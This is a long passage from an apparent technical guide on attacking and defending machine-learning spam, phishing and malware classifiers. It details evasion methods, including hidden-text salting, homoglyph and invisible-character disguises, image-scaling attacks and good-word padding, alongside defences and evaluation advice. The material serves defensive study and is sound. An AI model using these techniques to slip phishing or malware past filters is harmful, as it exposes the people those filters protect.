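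*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) supports the premise with a larger sample. It describes a manual examination of 6,000 detection failures and reports that relatively simple changes can defeat detectors. Deleting a logo, for example, defeats a detector that identifies brands by their logos.

The premise about whole systems is based on Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers, including some that do not use machine learning. The system responds after a delay and combines the results of several layers. A spammer whose post disappears an hour later can't tell which words caused it, so he has little to guide a step-by-step search. The company's mail filter reveals more to an attacker, because anyone with a test account can see how it classifies each message.

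Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A handful of contestants can't represent criminals, but the result shows that an attack can use few queries and still take many working hours. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the main expense is instead building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable traces.

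Researchers have paid little attention to these costs or to ordinary classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of those 88, 78 covered only deep learning (large neural networks). Three gave a cost in dollars, and none accounted for human effort.

### Surveys and incident reports

Many practitioners share this scepticism. When Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked about securing learned systems in a survey, one reply was "Why do so?" In a later paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compare the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They note that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is one part of a longer pipeline.

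Other organisations may not know how to begin. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. This weakens the argument from the incident database, since an organisation that lacks the means to protect its models may also fail to recognise an attack on them.

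The newest large incident report concerns the same weakness as the padded invoice, and the attack it describes doesn't require gradients. In July 2026 Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) described more than a million phishing messages, detected since April, that promised gift cards and expiring reward points. The attackers had added harmless stories and project notes in text invisible to the recipient, so that words such as "puppy" and "book" would offset words such as "rewards".

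Barracuda sells email security, and its figure of over one million phishing emails counts messages that it caught. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, presents the same messages as evasions. Calculating an attack success rate would also require the number that got through. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, calls the effect of hidden text on mail defences underexplored. A researcher quoted in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* had seen a few dozen attempts of this kind against AI filters in one week, but had not seen one work.

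Evidence of successful evasion has to come from messages that reached users. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected phishing messages that users at five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the companies' security layers. But the collection leaves out messages that got past the filter and also deceived the reader, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate either.

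### When the easy routes close

The best reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that the attacks seen today depend on the defences now in use. Spammers have no reason to search for subtle evasions while adding a paragraph about puppies might get a message past the filter. If a company blocks that trick, spammers are likely to turn to the next easiest attack, which won't appear in the records of past attacks.

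Barracuda's report contains some evidence that attackers adapt to defences without computing anything. Modern filters often force hidden text to show, so attackers now hide the same text in several ways at once, and it stays hidden if a filter undoes one of them. Cisco Talos likewise describes attackers who guess which features a filter uses and add text accordingly. Assuming that attackers know the defence is therefore separate from assuming that they compute gradients, and the evidence against the gradient assumption is no reason to stop assuming that they know the defence.

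Gradient tests can be useful even when the attacker has no access to gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of malware detection in Gmail, suggests that such an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best, and repeat. The study assumes that this search would resemble its own gradient attack, but the search would need more attempts, as well as feedback that some systems don't give. A gradient test therefore probably overestimates what such an attacker can do in the short term, but it can find weaknesses that they could exploit later.

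For the mail filter, it makes sense to test first with adaptive attacks that take little effort, such as new padding, rewording and hidden text. A defence that fails against those is not worth buying, however well it resists gradient attacks. One that stops them but fails against a gradient attack may be worth having if it costs little, though the company should expect to replace it at some point. Apruzzese and colleagues explicitly see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge.

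### Performance against attack strength

A single success rate depends on how much the tester let the attacker change. A security evaluation curve avoids this problem by plotting a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, produced such curves for spam filters that, like the company's, add up weights for the words in a message. Their attacker knows every weight and may add or disguise up to n_max words. He looks for the altered message x′ with the lowest score:

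minimise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

Here xᵢ is the original message's feature for word i, and wᵢ is that word's weight. The solution is for the attacker to go through the words from largest to smallest absolute weight, adding those with negative weights and disguising those with positive ones, until he has used up his changes. In the company's filter, disguising "urgent" lowers the score of the fraudster's invoice to 2.8, which is below the threshold, so he needs only one change. If he can only add words, he needs two. The label on an attack-strength axis therefore has to specify which kinds of change are counted.

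Biggio and colleagues trained spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 in order of date, as a real filter would have received them. They compared eight filters, made with two training methods and four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. Without an attack, the eight performed very similarly, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance dropped to zero after between 30 and 50 changed words, depending on the filter. The attacker edited feature vectors directly and could change any word without side effects, so a spammer with real messages would probably need more changes.

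One measure of a defence's performance is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, for false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. This area is useful for comparing designs, but it is a poor guide for a company that tolerates a false-positive rate of only 0.2%, because the range from 0 to 0.2% can contribute at most 2% of the maximum area. Such a company should measure the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, once for each attack strength.

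### Fair comparisons

The defended filter and the original have to be compared at the same false-positive rate, because lowering a filter's threshold can make it look robust. At a threshold of 2.5, a filter sends the padded invoice, which scores 2.7, to junk, but it also junks a genuine invoice that scores 2.8, from a new supplier whose domain is four days old. A fair test adjusts the original filter's threshold until both filters block the same share of legitimate mail.

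Equal false-positive rates are not enough to show that a defence works. Suppose the company tests a defence that removes from the filter's features every word a spammer could easily disguise. It sets the filters with and without the defence to a false-positive rate of 0.2%, runs 1,000 spam messages through each, then disguises the messages that each filter detected and runs them again.

| | Original filter | With the defence |
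|---|---|---|
| Spam detected before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Detected messages that get through once disguised | 450 | 150 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 25% |
| Spam still stopped under attack | 450 | 450 |

The attack success rate has halved, but the filter stops no more spam than before. The original filter caught 300 of the messages only because of words that the defence removed. The new version misses those 300 even without a disguise, so they no longer count as successful attacks. A fair comparison uses the remaining 600 messages, which both versions detect when undisguised. Disguise gets 150 of them past either version, a success rate of 25% for both. A test should therefore report the attack success rate against both classifiers on the same malicious objects, along with the share of all malicious objects that each one stops.

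The defence also lets 400 unaltered spam messages through, compared with 100 before. Whether a loss of clean performance is worth accepting depends on how common the attack is. Let p be the share of spam that spammers disguise. If a defence stops an extra share a of disguised spam and misses an extra share c of ordinary spam, it stops more spam overall only if

p · a > (1 − p) · c.

A defence that stops an extra 50% of disguised spam but misses an extra 2% of ordinary spam reduces the total that gets through only if p, the share of spam that is disguised, exceeds about 4%. Biggio and colleagues include the share of manipulated messages as a setting in their method, and put it at 100% in the spam test. That suits a test of the worst case, but it leaves out the extra ordinary spam that a defence may miss. The formula gives every message equal weight, so a company that fears one expensive fake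 invoice would have to weight messages by the damage they do. It also treats p as fixed, although spammers will disguise more of their mail once they find that disguise works.

The queries, working hours and money an attack takes also belong in the results. Attacks can rank differently on each measure, as the phishing contest shows. Computing time alone is weak evidence of robustness, and Athalye and colleagues reject the idea that a defence is more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds rather than one. A disguise can also lose the attacker victims if people notice it. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people to judge web pages, some of which the researchers had altered to get past a detector. People recognised more than 80% of the phishing pages with added typing errors. When the alteration was a row of small images at the bottom, they recognised 58% of the pages that fitted on the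 screen and 27% of those that had to be scrolled to show the images. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so people at work would probably notice less.

### A checklist for reading test results

- Did the attacker know the defence, and did someone design the attack for this particular defence?
- Did the testers try attacks that don't need a gradient, and look for the signs of a hidden one?
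- Could a real attacker make these changes, and would the result still work on its victim?
- What feedback did the attacker get, and how much time and money did he need?
- How does performance fall as the attack gets stronger?
- Did both classifiers have the same false-positive rate?
- Did the testers compare them on the same malicious objects, and count those that got through without an attack?
- How much clean performance did the defence cost?

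## Feature extraction: attacks on what the classifier is shown

If the fraudster can change the numbers the mail filter works on without changing what the recipient reads, he doesn't need harmless words to outweigh "urgent" and "invoice". Three kinds of gap in feature extractors let him do this.

First, an extractor discards part of the object, such as the order of the words in a message. Some extractors skip content to save time, as Gmail's does when it reads only part of a file.

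Second, an extractor can interpret the object differently from the person or program that will use it. For example, an extractor compares characters by their numerical codes, but characters with different codes can look the same when a mail program displays them.

Third, an extractor may have no way to represent anything new. The filter has weights only for words in its training data, so a new word adds nothing to the score. Android malware detectors have the same problem. In *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), 85% of the distinct features in the test apps had never occurred in the training year.

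The gaps can combine. If the fraudster replaces the "e" in "urgent" with the lookalike Cyrillic letter, the recipient still reads "urgent", but the extractor ignores the word because the altered spelling is not on its list. The invoice then scores 2.8 and reaches the inbox.

### Text that looks the same

Most computers store text in Unicode, a standard that gives a number to each of more than 140,000 characters. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to alter the stored text while leaving its appearance the same, or nearly so:

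- **Look-alike characters**, such as the Cyrillic "e". Specialists call them homoglyphs.
- **Invisible characters**, such as a space of zero width, which can split "invoice" into two unknown fragments.
- **Reordering.** Control characters make a program display a stretch of text from right to left, so text stored backwards appears forwards. A message that shows the account number 1234 can contain 4321.
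- **Deletion.** The attacker adds a letter followed by a backspace. The display removes the letter, but the extractor still reads it.

Spammers knew some of these tricks before researchers studied them. Boucher and colleagues mention that in 2018, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed zero-width characters in extortion emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that in late 2018, attackers got malicious links past the protection in Microsoft's Office 365 by putting such characters inside the links.

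Boucher and colleagues found effective changes with a search that needs only the model's output. It starts with 32 random sets of changes and improves them over at most ten rounds. They tested it on IBM's classifier for toxic comments, using 250 abusive sentences with up to five changes in each. Look-alikes, reordering and deletion reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the software that splits the text into words ignored them. An attack took 18 seconds on average.

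Keeping the model's scores private won't stop disguised text, because this search works almost as well without them. In a test on a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, attacks with five changes succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with scores and 79.6% with verdicts alone.

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested similar disguises on text-message filters. The table gives the share of spam that four of the filters detected. The support vector machine and the random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, both work from the words in a message, as the company's filter does. BERT is a neural network for language, and Mezo is an Android app.

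| Filter | Unaltered | Look-alike characters | Invisible characters | A letter missing from spam words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 76.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Random forest | 61.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 41.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Mezo | 89.6% | 41.2% | 42.6% | 59.4% |

The two word-based filters did equally badly with look-alike and invisible characters, as one would expect if either disguise just stops words from matching the filter's list. The last column matters for the choice of defence because a missing letter is an ordinary typing error, which a check for unusual characters would not catch.

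### A picture that changes when it shrinks

Many image classifiers accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks each picture first. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can build a picture whose content changes when common software shrinks it. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) reproduces one of its examples, in which a group of sheep turns into a wolf. If the company added a classifier that looks for copied bank logos, a fraudster could send a picture that shows the recipient a logo but becomes a meadow when it is shrunk for the classifier.

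The attack works because some scaling methods ignore most of the picture. Take a row of eight pixels, each with a brightness of 240 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and reduce it to two pixels. The nearest-neighbour method copies one pixel from each block of four and ignores the others. Suppose it copies the third and the seventh, and the attacker sets those two to 20:

240, 240, **20**, 240 | 240, 240, **20**, 240 → 20, 20

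The small row is now almost black, although six of the eight original pixels are still bright. In a square picture, the attacker needs to change an even smaller proportion of the pixels. Shrinking a picture from 2,240 pixels a side to 224 by this method uses only one pixel in 100, so the attacker can spread the changes thinly enough for a viewer to miss them. Methods that blend a few neighbouring pixels have the same weakness when they shrink a picture a lot, because they still skip most of its pixels.

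Averaging each block of four gives a different result:

(240 + 240 + 20 + 240) / 4 = 185

Each pixel now contributes a quarter of the result. To bring the average down to 20, the attacker must reduce the block's total from 960 to 80, which also darkens the original row. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives two conditions for a successful attack: the large picture must be indistinguishable from the unaltered one, and its shrunken version must be close to the attacker's target. Averaging makes it very hard to meet both conditions.

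Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size. The same picture therefore works on any classifier that uses the same scaling step. The attack can also poison training data, because a person who checks the full-size pictures sees sheep while the model trains on a wolf. In August 2020, TU Braunschweig (2020) said that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind. Disguised text has a longer history of criminal use, so the company has more reason to deal with that first.

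### Changes that survive the journey

Pierazzi and colleagues' four constraints on attacks with real objects apply to both disguises:

| Constraint | Look-alike letter in a message | Picture hidden by scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The sender can type any character | The sender can set any pixel |
| Preserved meaning | The recipient must still read "urgent" | The recipient must still see the logo |
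| Plausibility | The letter must look right in the recipient's font | The altered pixels must not show up as specks |
| Robustness to preprocessing | No mail server or filter may convert the letter first | No program may resize the picture first |

Salman and colleagues checked the last constraint by sending ten messages of each kind between phones, over ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact on an Android phone and an iPhone. Reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character. When they fed altered text directly to the most accurate public model they tried, however, reordering cut its detection rate from 96.4% to 35.7%, about as much as look-alikes did (36.0%). The delivery test used a single SIM card in one country, and email may treat control characters differently, so the company would have to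 repeat the test with its own mail server.

A test that changes only the vector leaves out even more. Herzog and colleagues call its result only a theoretical upper bound. In the mail filter, the most effective single change to the invoice's vector is to switch on "the company has written to this sender before", which editing the message cannot do. A company that relied on the vector test might spend its budget protecting the sender history, while a single Cyrillic letter would still get the invoice through.

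A vector test can also miss real attacks, because the upper bound holds only if the tester allows every change to the vector that an attacker could cause. Tests of image classifiers often allow only a small change to each pixel of the shrunken picture. A scaling attack replaces the whole shrunken picture, so a classifier could pass the test and still accept the wolf.

### Converting text to one standard form

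The company can repair most disguised text before the extractor counts any words. It cleans a copy of the message, so the recipient still gets the original. The cleaning code carries out any deletions and puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. It then removes invisible characters and replaces each look-alike with its usual counterpart.

Look-alike characters are difficult to convert. Many programming languages include Unicode's own normalisation, which turns decorative and full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves the Cyrillic "e" unchanged because it is a proper letter of another alphabet. The company therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that people may confuse, but Boucher and colleagues consider it daunting to build a good table because the standard is so large. Replacing look-alikes can also garble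 normal Russian text, so a company with Russian customers should convert only words that mix alphabets.

This defence does not require retraining, because ordinary messages keep nearly the same features and "urgent" gets its old weight back. The company would have to retrain only if it wanted to use the disguise itself as evidence, for example by adding a feature for words that mix alphabets. Few honest senders write such words, so the feature would probably get a high weight.

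Boucher and colleagues tested a more general version that needs no table. Their code draws the text as an image and character-recognition software reads it back, so the classifier receives roughly what a person would see. They tried this on a translation model, with 500 altered sentences for each of the four attack methods. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. The model again needed no retraining, but its translation-quality score on unaltered text fell by 6.2% because the recognition software sometimes misread normal letters.

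The researchers reused attacks that they had built against the undefended model, so the test was not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for characters that people read correctly but the software misreads. Look-alikes would be a starting point, because Boucher and colleagues found that the software misread them more often than normal text. The perfect result for invisible characters is more likely to hold, because a character that leaves no mark on the image can't affect what the software reads.

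### Misspellings and Google's RETVec

Standard forms don't help with visible misspellings. A spammer can write "invoce" in plain Latin letters, and the filter has no weight for it. In the table above, one missing letter per spam word harmed the support vector machine more than look-alikes did. A spell checker could correct some of these words, but it would also alter names and product codes.

One alternative is to change how the extractor represents text, so that similar-looking text gets similar numbers. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) explored this by representing each character by its appearance, alongside adversarial training and rules that restore the original characters. Google's RETVec applies the idea to whole words, using a small neural network to turn a word's characters into 256 numbers. Google trained it to give a word and its misspellings similar numbers, so the numbers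 for "invoce" are close to those for "invoice". RETVec has no fixed list of words, so it can also represent new ones.

In 2023 Google reported that replacing the previous text encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec had raised the detection rate by 38% and lowered the false-positive rate by 19.4%. Moving the threshold alone can't improve both rates at once, and these results come from a working system with real attackers. But Google didn't give the starting rates. If the 38% is a relative increase, the old detection rate was at most about 72%, so the figure may describe one classifier that handles difficult mail rather than Gmail's protection as a whole.

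The figures also don't isolate RETVec's resistance to disguised text. A classifier must be retrained to use the new encoder, so part of the gain could come from fresh training data, or from better handling of ordinary spam, new words or other languages. To separate these effects, Google would have to retrain the old and new versions on the same mail and report each version's attack success rate on the same disguised messages.

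Adopting RETVec would be a large change for the company. The company's current filter has one weight for "invoice", whereas RETVec supplies 256 numbers for each word in the message. The company would have to decide how to combine these numbers, retrain the filter and choose a new threshold. A linear model might not make good use of them, so the company would probably replace it with a neural network. Cleaning the text before classifying it takes far less work and deals with the disguises that readers can't see.

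### Scaling that uses every pixel

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) proposes two ways to stop scaling attacks. The company can use a scaling method in which every pixel affects the result, such as averaging. Or it can keep its current method and, before scaling, overwrite the pixels that the method will read, using values estimated from their neighbours. This second defence would return the two dark pixels in the row of eight to about 240.

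Quiring and colleagues report that their defence prevents all variants of the attack, and they tested it against both adaptive attackers and attackers who did not know about it. The arithmetic supports their claim for the method that uses every pixel, because an attacker who knows about the averaging still has to darken the whole block. *Decamouflage* (2020), which proposes detecting scaling attacks instead, argues that the defence is incompatible with existing scaling methods and that estimating pixels degrades the picture.

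Neither repair requires retraining. But the shrunken pictures will differ slightly from those in the training data, so the company should measure clean performance again before it switches.

A later paper, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021), attacks the scaling step and the classifier as one system, using only the classifier's decisions. It finds most existing scaling defences ineffective when the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the classifier. This is compatible with the earlier result because the attacker's goal is different. The shrunken picture no longer has to look like a wolf to a person, as long as the classifier gives the wrong answer. Safe scaling therefore removes an attack that works on any classifier and needs no queries, but it doesn't fix the classifier's own weaknesses.

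The company could also look for manipulated pictures. A simple check shrinks a picture, enlarges the result and compares it with the original. An unaltered picture becomes blurred, while an attack picture that showed sheep now shows a wolf. Quiring, Müller and Rieck developed stronger detection methods, which reliably found attacks on the whole picture even when the attacker adapted to them. They also report good results when the attacker changed only a small part. Detection doesn't change the classifier, and unlike safe scaling, it tells the company that someone tried to attack.

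### Feature squeezing

Averaging pixels removes a particular gap in the extractor. Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed in 2017, is meant to remove small adversarial changes in general by making the input less precise. One version rounds brightness values. With 16 levels in place of 256, the rounded value is

Q(x) = 16 · round(x / 16).

Rounding changes a pixel's brightness from 100 to 96. If an attacker raises the brightness to 103, it still rounds to 96, so the attacker's change disappears from the rounded picture. The defender runs the classifier on the picture before and after rounding, and treats a large difference between the two answers as a sign of attack. The classifier does not need retraining.

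Rounding is weak at the boundaries between levels. A brightness of 103 rounds to 96 and one of 105 rounds to 112, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 16. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose pixels close to a boundary, or search for a picture that gets the same wrong answer before and after rounding, so there is no difference to detect. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues used adaptive attacks of this sort to get past feature squeezing with small changes.

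Rounding has remained attractive because it adds little computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) report that feature squeezing takes 1.3 times the ordinary computation, and warn that adaptive attacks may defeat it. Their own defence for a malware classifier rounds features more coarsely when the classifier is less certain, and uses a second classifier, which must be trained separately, for doubtful files. White-box attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time against this defence, compared with 28.6% against adversarial training. The defence lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%, to 91.0%.

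Those results need an independent test. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi attribute their best result partly to the way rounding disrupts gradients, an effect that made several earlier defences look strong until they were properly attacked. They included adaptive attacks and a way to pass gradients through the rounding step. But most of their attacks changed feature values that the extractor had already computed, so the success rates don't measure how many working malicious programs would get through. Their figure for total computation, 1.76 times the ordinary amount, is also hard to reconcile with a method that runs the network ten times to measure its uncertainty.

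Rounding would barely help the company's filter because its features are already 0 or 1. Putting a Cyrillic letter in "urgent" changes one of them from 1 to 0, the largest change possible.

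## Limiting what can count as evidence of innocence

Cleaning up the text recovers suspicious words that a spammer has disguised, but it doesn't affect the harmless words he has added. He has no need to disguise those, so they still lower the spam score.

A simple spam filter might send any message that scores 1.0 or more to junk. Suppose a spam message scores 3.5, and each harmless word the spammer adds subtracts 0.5. Five added words lower the score to 1.0, so the message still goes to junk. A sixth lowers it to 0.5, and the message reaches the inbox with all of its suspicious words intact. To stop such additive attacks, a company can limit how far harmless content lowers the score, or prevent it from lowering the score at all.

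### How many good words a spammer needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two linear filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. A naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. A maximum-entropy filter fits all the weights together. The table shows roughly how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The number in brackets is how many test messages the spammer must send beforehand.

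| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess good words without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Use the first good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Search for the strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The best guesses were words common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them.

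To test words, the spammer turns a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the verdict changes, which gives him a message that is only just spam. He adds dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets it into the inbox is a good word. The fraudster could do this with his test account, since the method needs only verdicts.

With both filters at a 10% false-positive rate, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so it would do better in an ordinary test. But its strongest harmless word supplied 63% of the score reduction needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek found both filters easier to evade at a 5% false-positive rate. A lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, so the spammer doesn't have to lower a message's score as much. The company's filter, at 0.2%, would probably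 be even easier to evade.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published an additive attack on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. The attackers appended harmless text from a video game's program file to malware. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the product then missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs, and all of the top ten from May 2019. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity, for *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the work took about a week, including writing the blog post.

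CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's success rate as about 85% as reported, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. An attacker would need little effort at either rate, because he can append text without rewriting the malware. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances.

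BlackBerry repaired the product by adding checks for tampering to the feature extractor, changing the model to detect when some features became "proportionally overweight", and removing the features that attackers could manipulate most easily. CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow other attacks. It based that prediction on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such attacks harder. Neither organisation reports testing the repaired product against newly chosen strings.

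### Limits on the weights

Lowd and Meek tried penalising large weights more heavily when they trained the maximum-entropy filter. Spammers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, set fixed limits instead. They worked on Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware whose features record, for example, which permissions an app requests and which network addresses it contains. Their version is called Sec-SVM. In the notation of *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), slightly simplified, its training job minimises

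½ Σ wₖ² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), subject to lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ.

Here wₖ is the weight of feature k, and f(xᵢ) is the score of app i. The label yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless app, and C determines how much errors matter compared with large weights. Only the limits lₖ and uₖ distinguish this from the ordinary support vector machine that Drebin uses. They force training to spread the weight over many features instead of relying on a few very strong ones.

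In the simple filter, a lower limit of −0.1 on each word's weight would force the spammer to add 26 harmless words instead of six. But if the designer also caps the weight of suspicious words at +0.1, a message would need 35 of them to score 3.5. Dividing every weight and the threshold by five would not help, because the spammer would still need only six harmless words. The limits help only if they make harmless words weaker relative to the distance between a typical spam message's score and the threshold.

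Demontis and colleagues simulated evasion attacks and report that Sec-SVM withstood them better than other classifiers, including some designed for security. Without an attack, Sec-SVM's detection rate was only slightly lower than Drebin's. Pierazzi and colleagues explain this by citing evidence that ordinary support vector machines rely too much on a subset of features.

Sec-SVM is easy to adopt. After each training step, Pierazzi and colleagues cut back any weight that exceeded the limit, and the finished model still just adds up weights. But Sec-SVM only raises the number of features an attacker must change, which is a poor measure of effort because a pasted paragraph or a borrowed piece of code can change many features at once.

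### Scores that additions cannot lower

In a monotone classifier, adding features can never lower the suspicion score. Formally, if no feature has a lower value in x′ than in x, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). A linear filter is monotone if it has no negative weights. The spam message that scores 3.5 will then score at least 3.5 after any number of additions.

This protection makes the filter more likely to junk legitimate mail. Suppose a legitimate message contains one suspicious word, worth +2.0, and four harmless ones, worth −2.0 together. It used to score 0, but the harmless words no longer count, so it now scores 2.0 and goes to junk. To deliver it, the company has to raise the threshold, for example to 2.5. The filter will then miss spam whose suspicious words total only 2.0, including unpadded spam that it used to catch.

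The company can avoid part of this drawback by constraining only the features that an attacker can add. In its own filter, "agenda" and "minutes" must lose their negative weights. The −2.5 for a sender the company has written to before can stay, since the fraudster can't obtain it by editing his message. The padded invoice then scores 4.0 instead of 2.7 and goes to junk, while a known supplier's urgent invoice still scores −0.5.

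Tree ensembles can also be monotone. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used XGBoost, a common library for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost offers monotonicity as a setting. Suppose a tree splits messages by whether they contain "invoice". The library sets a boundary value between the two branches. Results on the "no" branch may not exceed it, results on the "yes" branch may not fall below it, and the same limits apply to every later split. Each tree is therefore monotone, and so is their sum. LightGBM, another common library, has a similar setting. A company that already uses either library can turn the setting on and retrain, though it will need a new threshold.

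In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz prove that any classifier that resists all the changes in a given threat model can be described as a monotone classifier working on suitably transformed features. The intuition is that objects can be ranked by which ones the attacker can turn into which others, and a robust classifier's verdict never changes from malicious to harmless as the attacker moves along that ranking. The proof doesn't show how to find the right features, so Gimenez and colleagues propose a method that learns the transformation together with the classifier.

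The principle also applies to detectors that watch programs as they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which each new line of a program's activity log can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. Malware then gains nothing by performing harmless-looking actions. Harmless programs can't lower their scores either, so designers would need to check whether false positives increase the longer programs run.

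### Features that attackers cannot easily change

Monotone classifiers are useful only if attackers find it hard to remove suspicious features. Incer and colleagues therefore examined 13 categories of features from an earlier malware detector and kept eight. They kept imported library functions because malware usually needs the ones it imports, even though an attacker can easily add more. They dropped network addresses because an attacker can change them by moving servers.

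Some features are easy for an attacker to remove but hard to add. An attacker can strip the digital signature from a program, but Incer and colleagues judged it difficult to get malware signed by a trusted organisation, so they kept signatures as evidence of innocence. Microsoft weakens this assumption with reports that attackers have posed as legitimate businesses to obtain signing certificates, and that the LockerGoga ransomware carried a trusted signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

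Incer and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier that could use every feature. They call this drop the "cost of security". It combines the effects of the monotone constraint and of discarding features, so it doesn't measure either effect alone.

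Microsoft accepts lower detection from its monotone models because it runs them alongside ordinary ones. It first added them to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, and says that one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. That figure doesn't measure how much of the malware contained added harmless features. Microsoft also uses another classifier to combine the models' results. If a low score from an ordinary model can reduce the combined score, the combination is not monotone.

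An attacker has to keep some features for an attack to work. Researchers call these conserved features. In 2019, Liang Tong and colleagues trained detectors of malicious PDF files on simulated changes to feature vectors. This gave limited protection to detectors that examine a document's structure, but protection improved significantly when the simulated attacker could not change the conserved features.

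A conserved feature need not be suspicious, since genuine invoices need an account number just as fake ones do. The company would do better to check whether the account number differs from the one on the supplier's earlier invoices. The fraudster can't avoid that difference if he wants the money, and few genuine invoices show it.

### Trees trained for the worst case

Another approach hardens tree ensembles against small changes in any direction. Alex Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that boosted trees and random forests for recognising handwritten digits were extremely easy to evade. They hardened the boosted trees by adding evasive examples in each round of training, and reported no loss of accuracy.

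In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues changed how training chooses the splits. Suppose a tree could split messages by whether the sender's domain is more than seven days old, and a spammer can wait up to three extra days. Spam from a five-day-old domain could then end up on either side of the split. Ordinary training judges the split by where the examples are now, while their method estimates how well it would work if the attacker moved such examples to whichever side is worse for the classifier. In their tests, this made tree ensembles substantially more robust.

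This suits numerical features better than words, which are either present or absent. If the training method assumes that a spammer can change all of these features, hardly any split is useful, and if it assumes he can change none, the method is the same as ordinary training.

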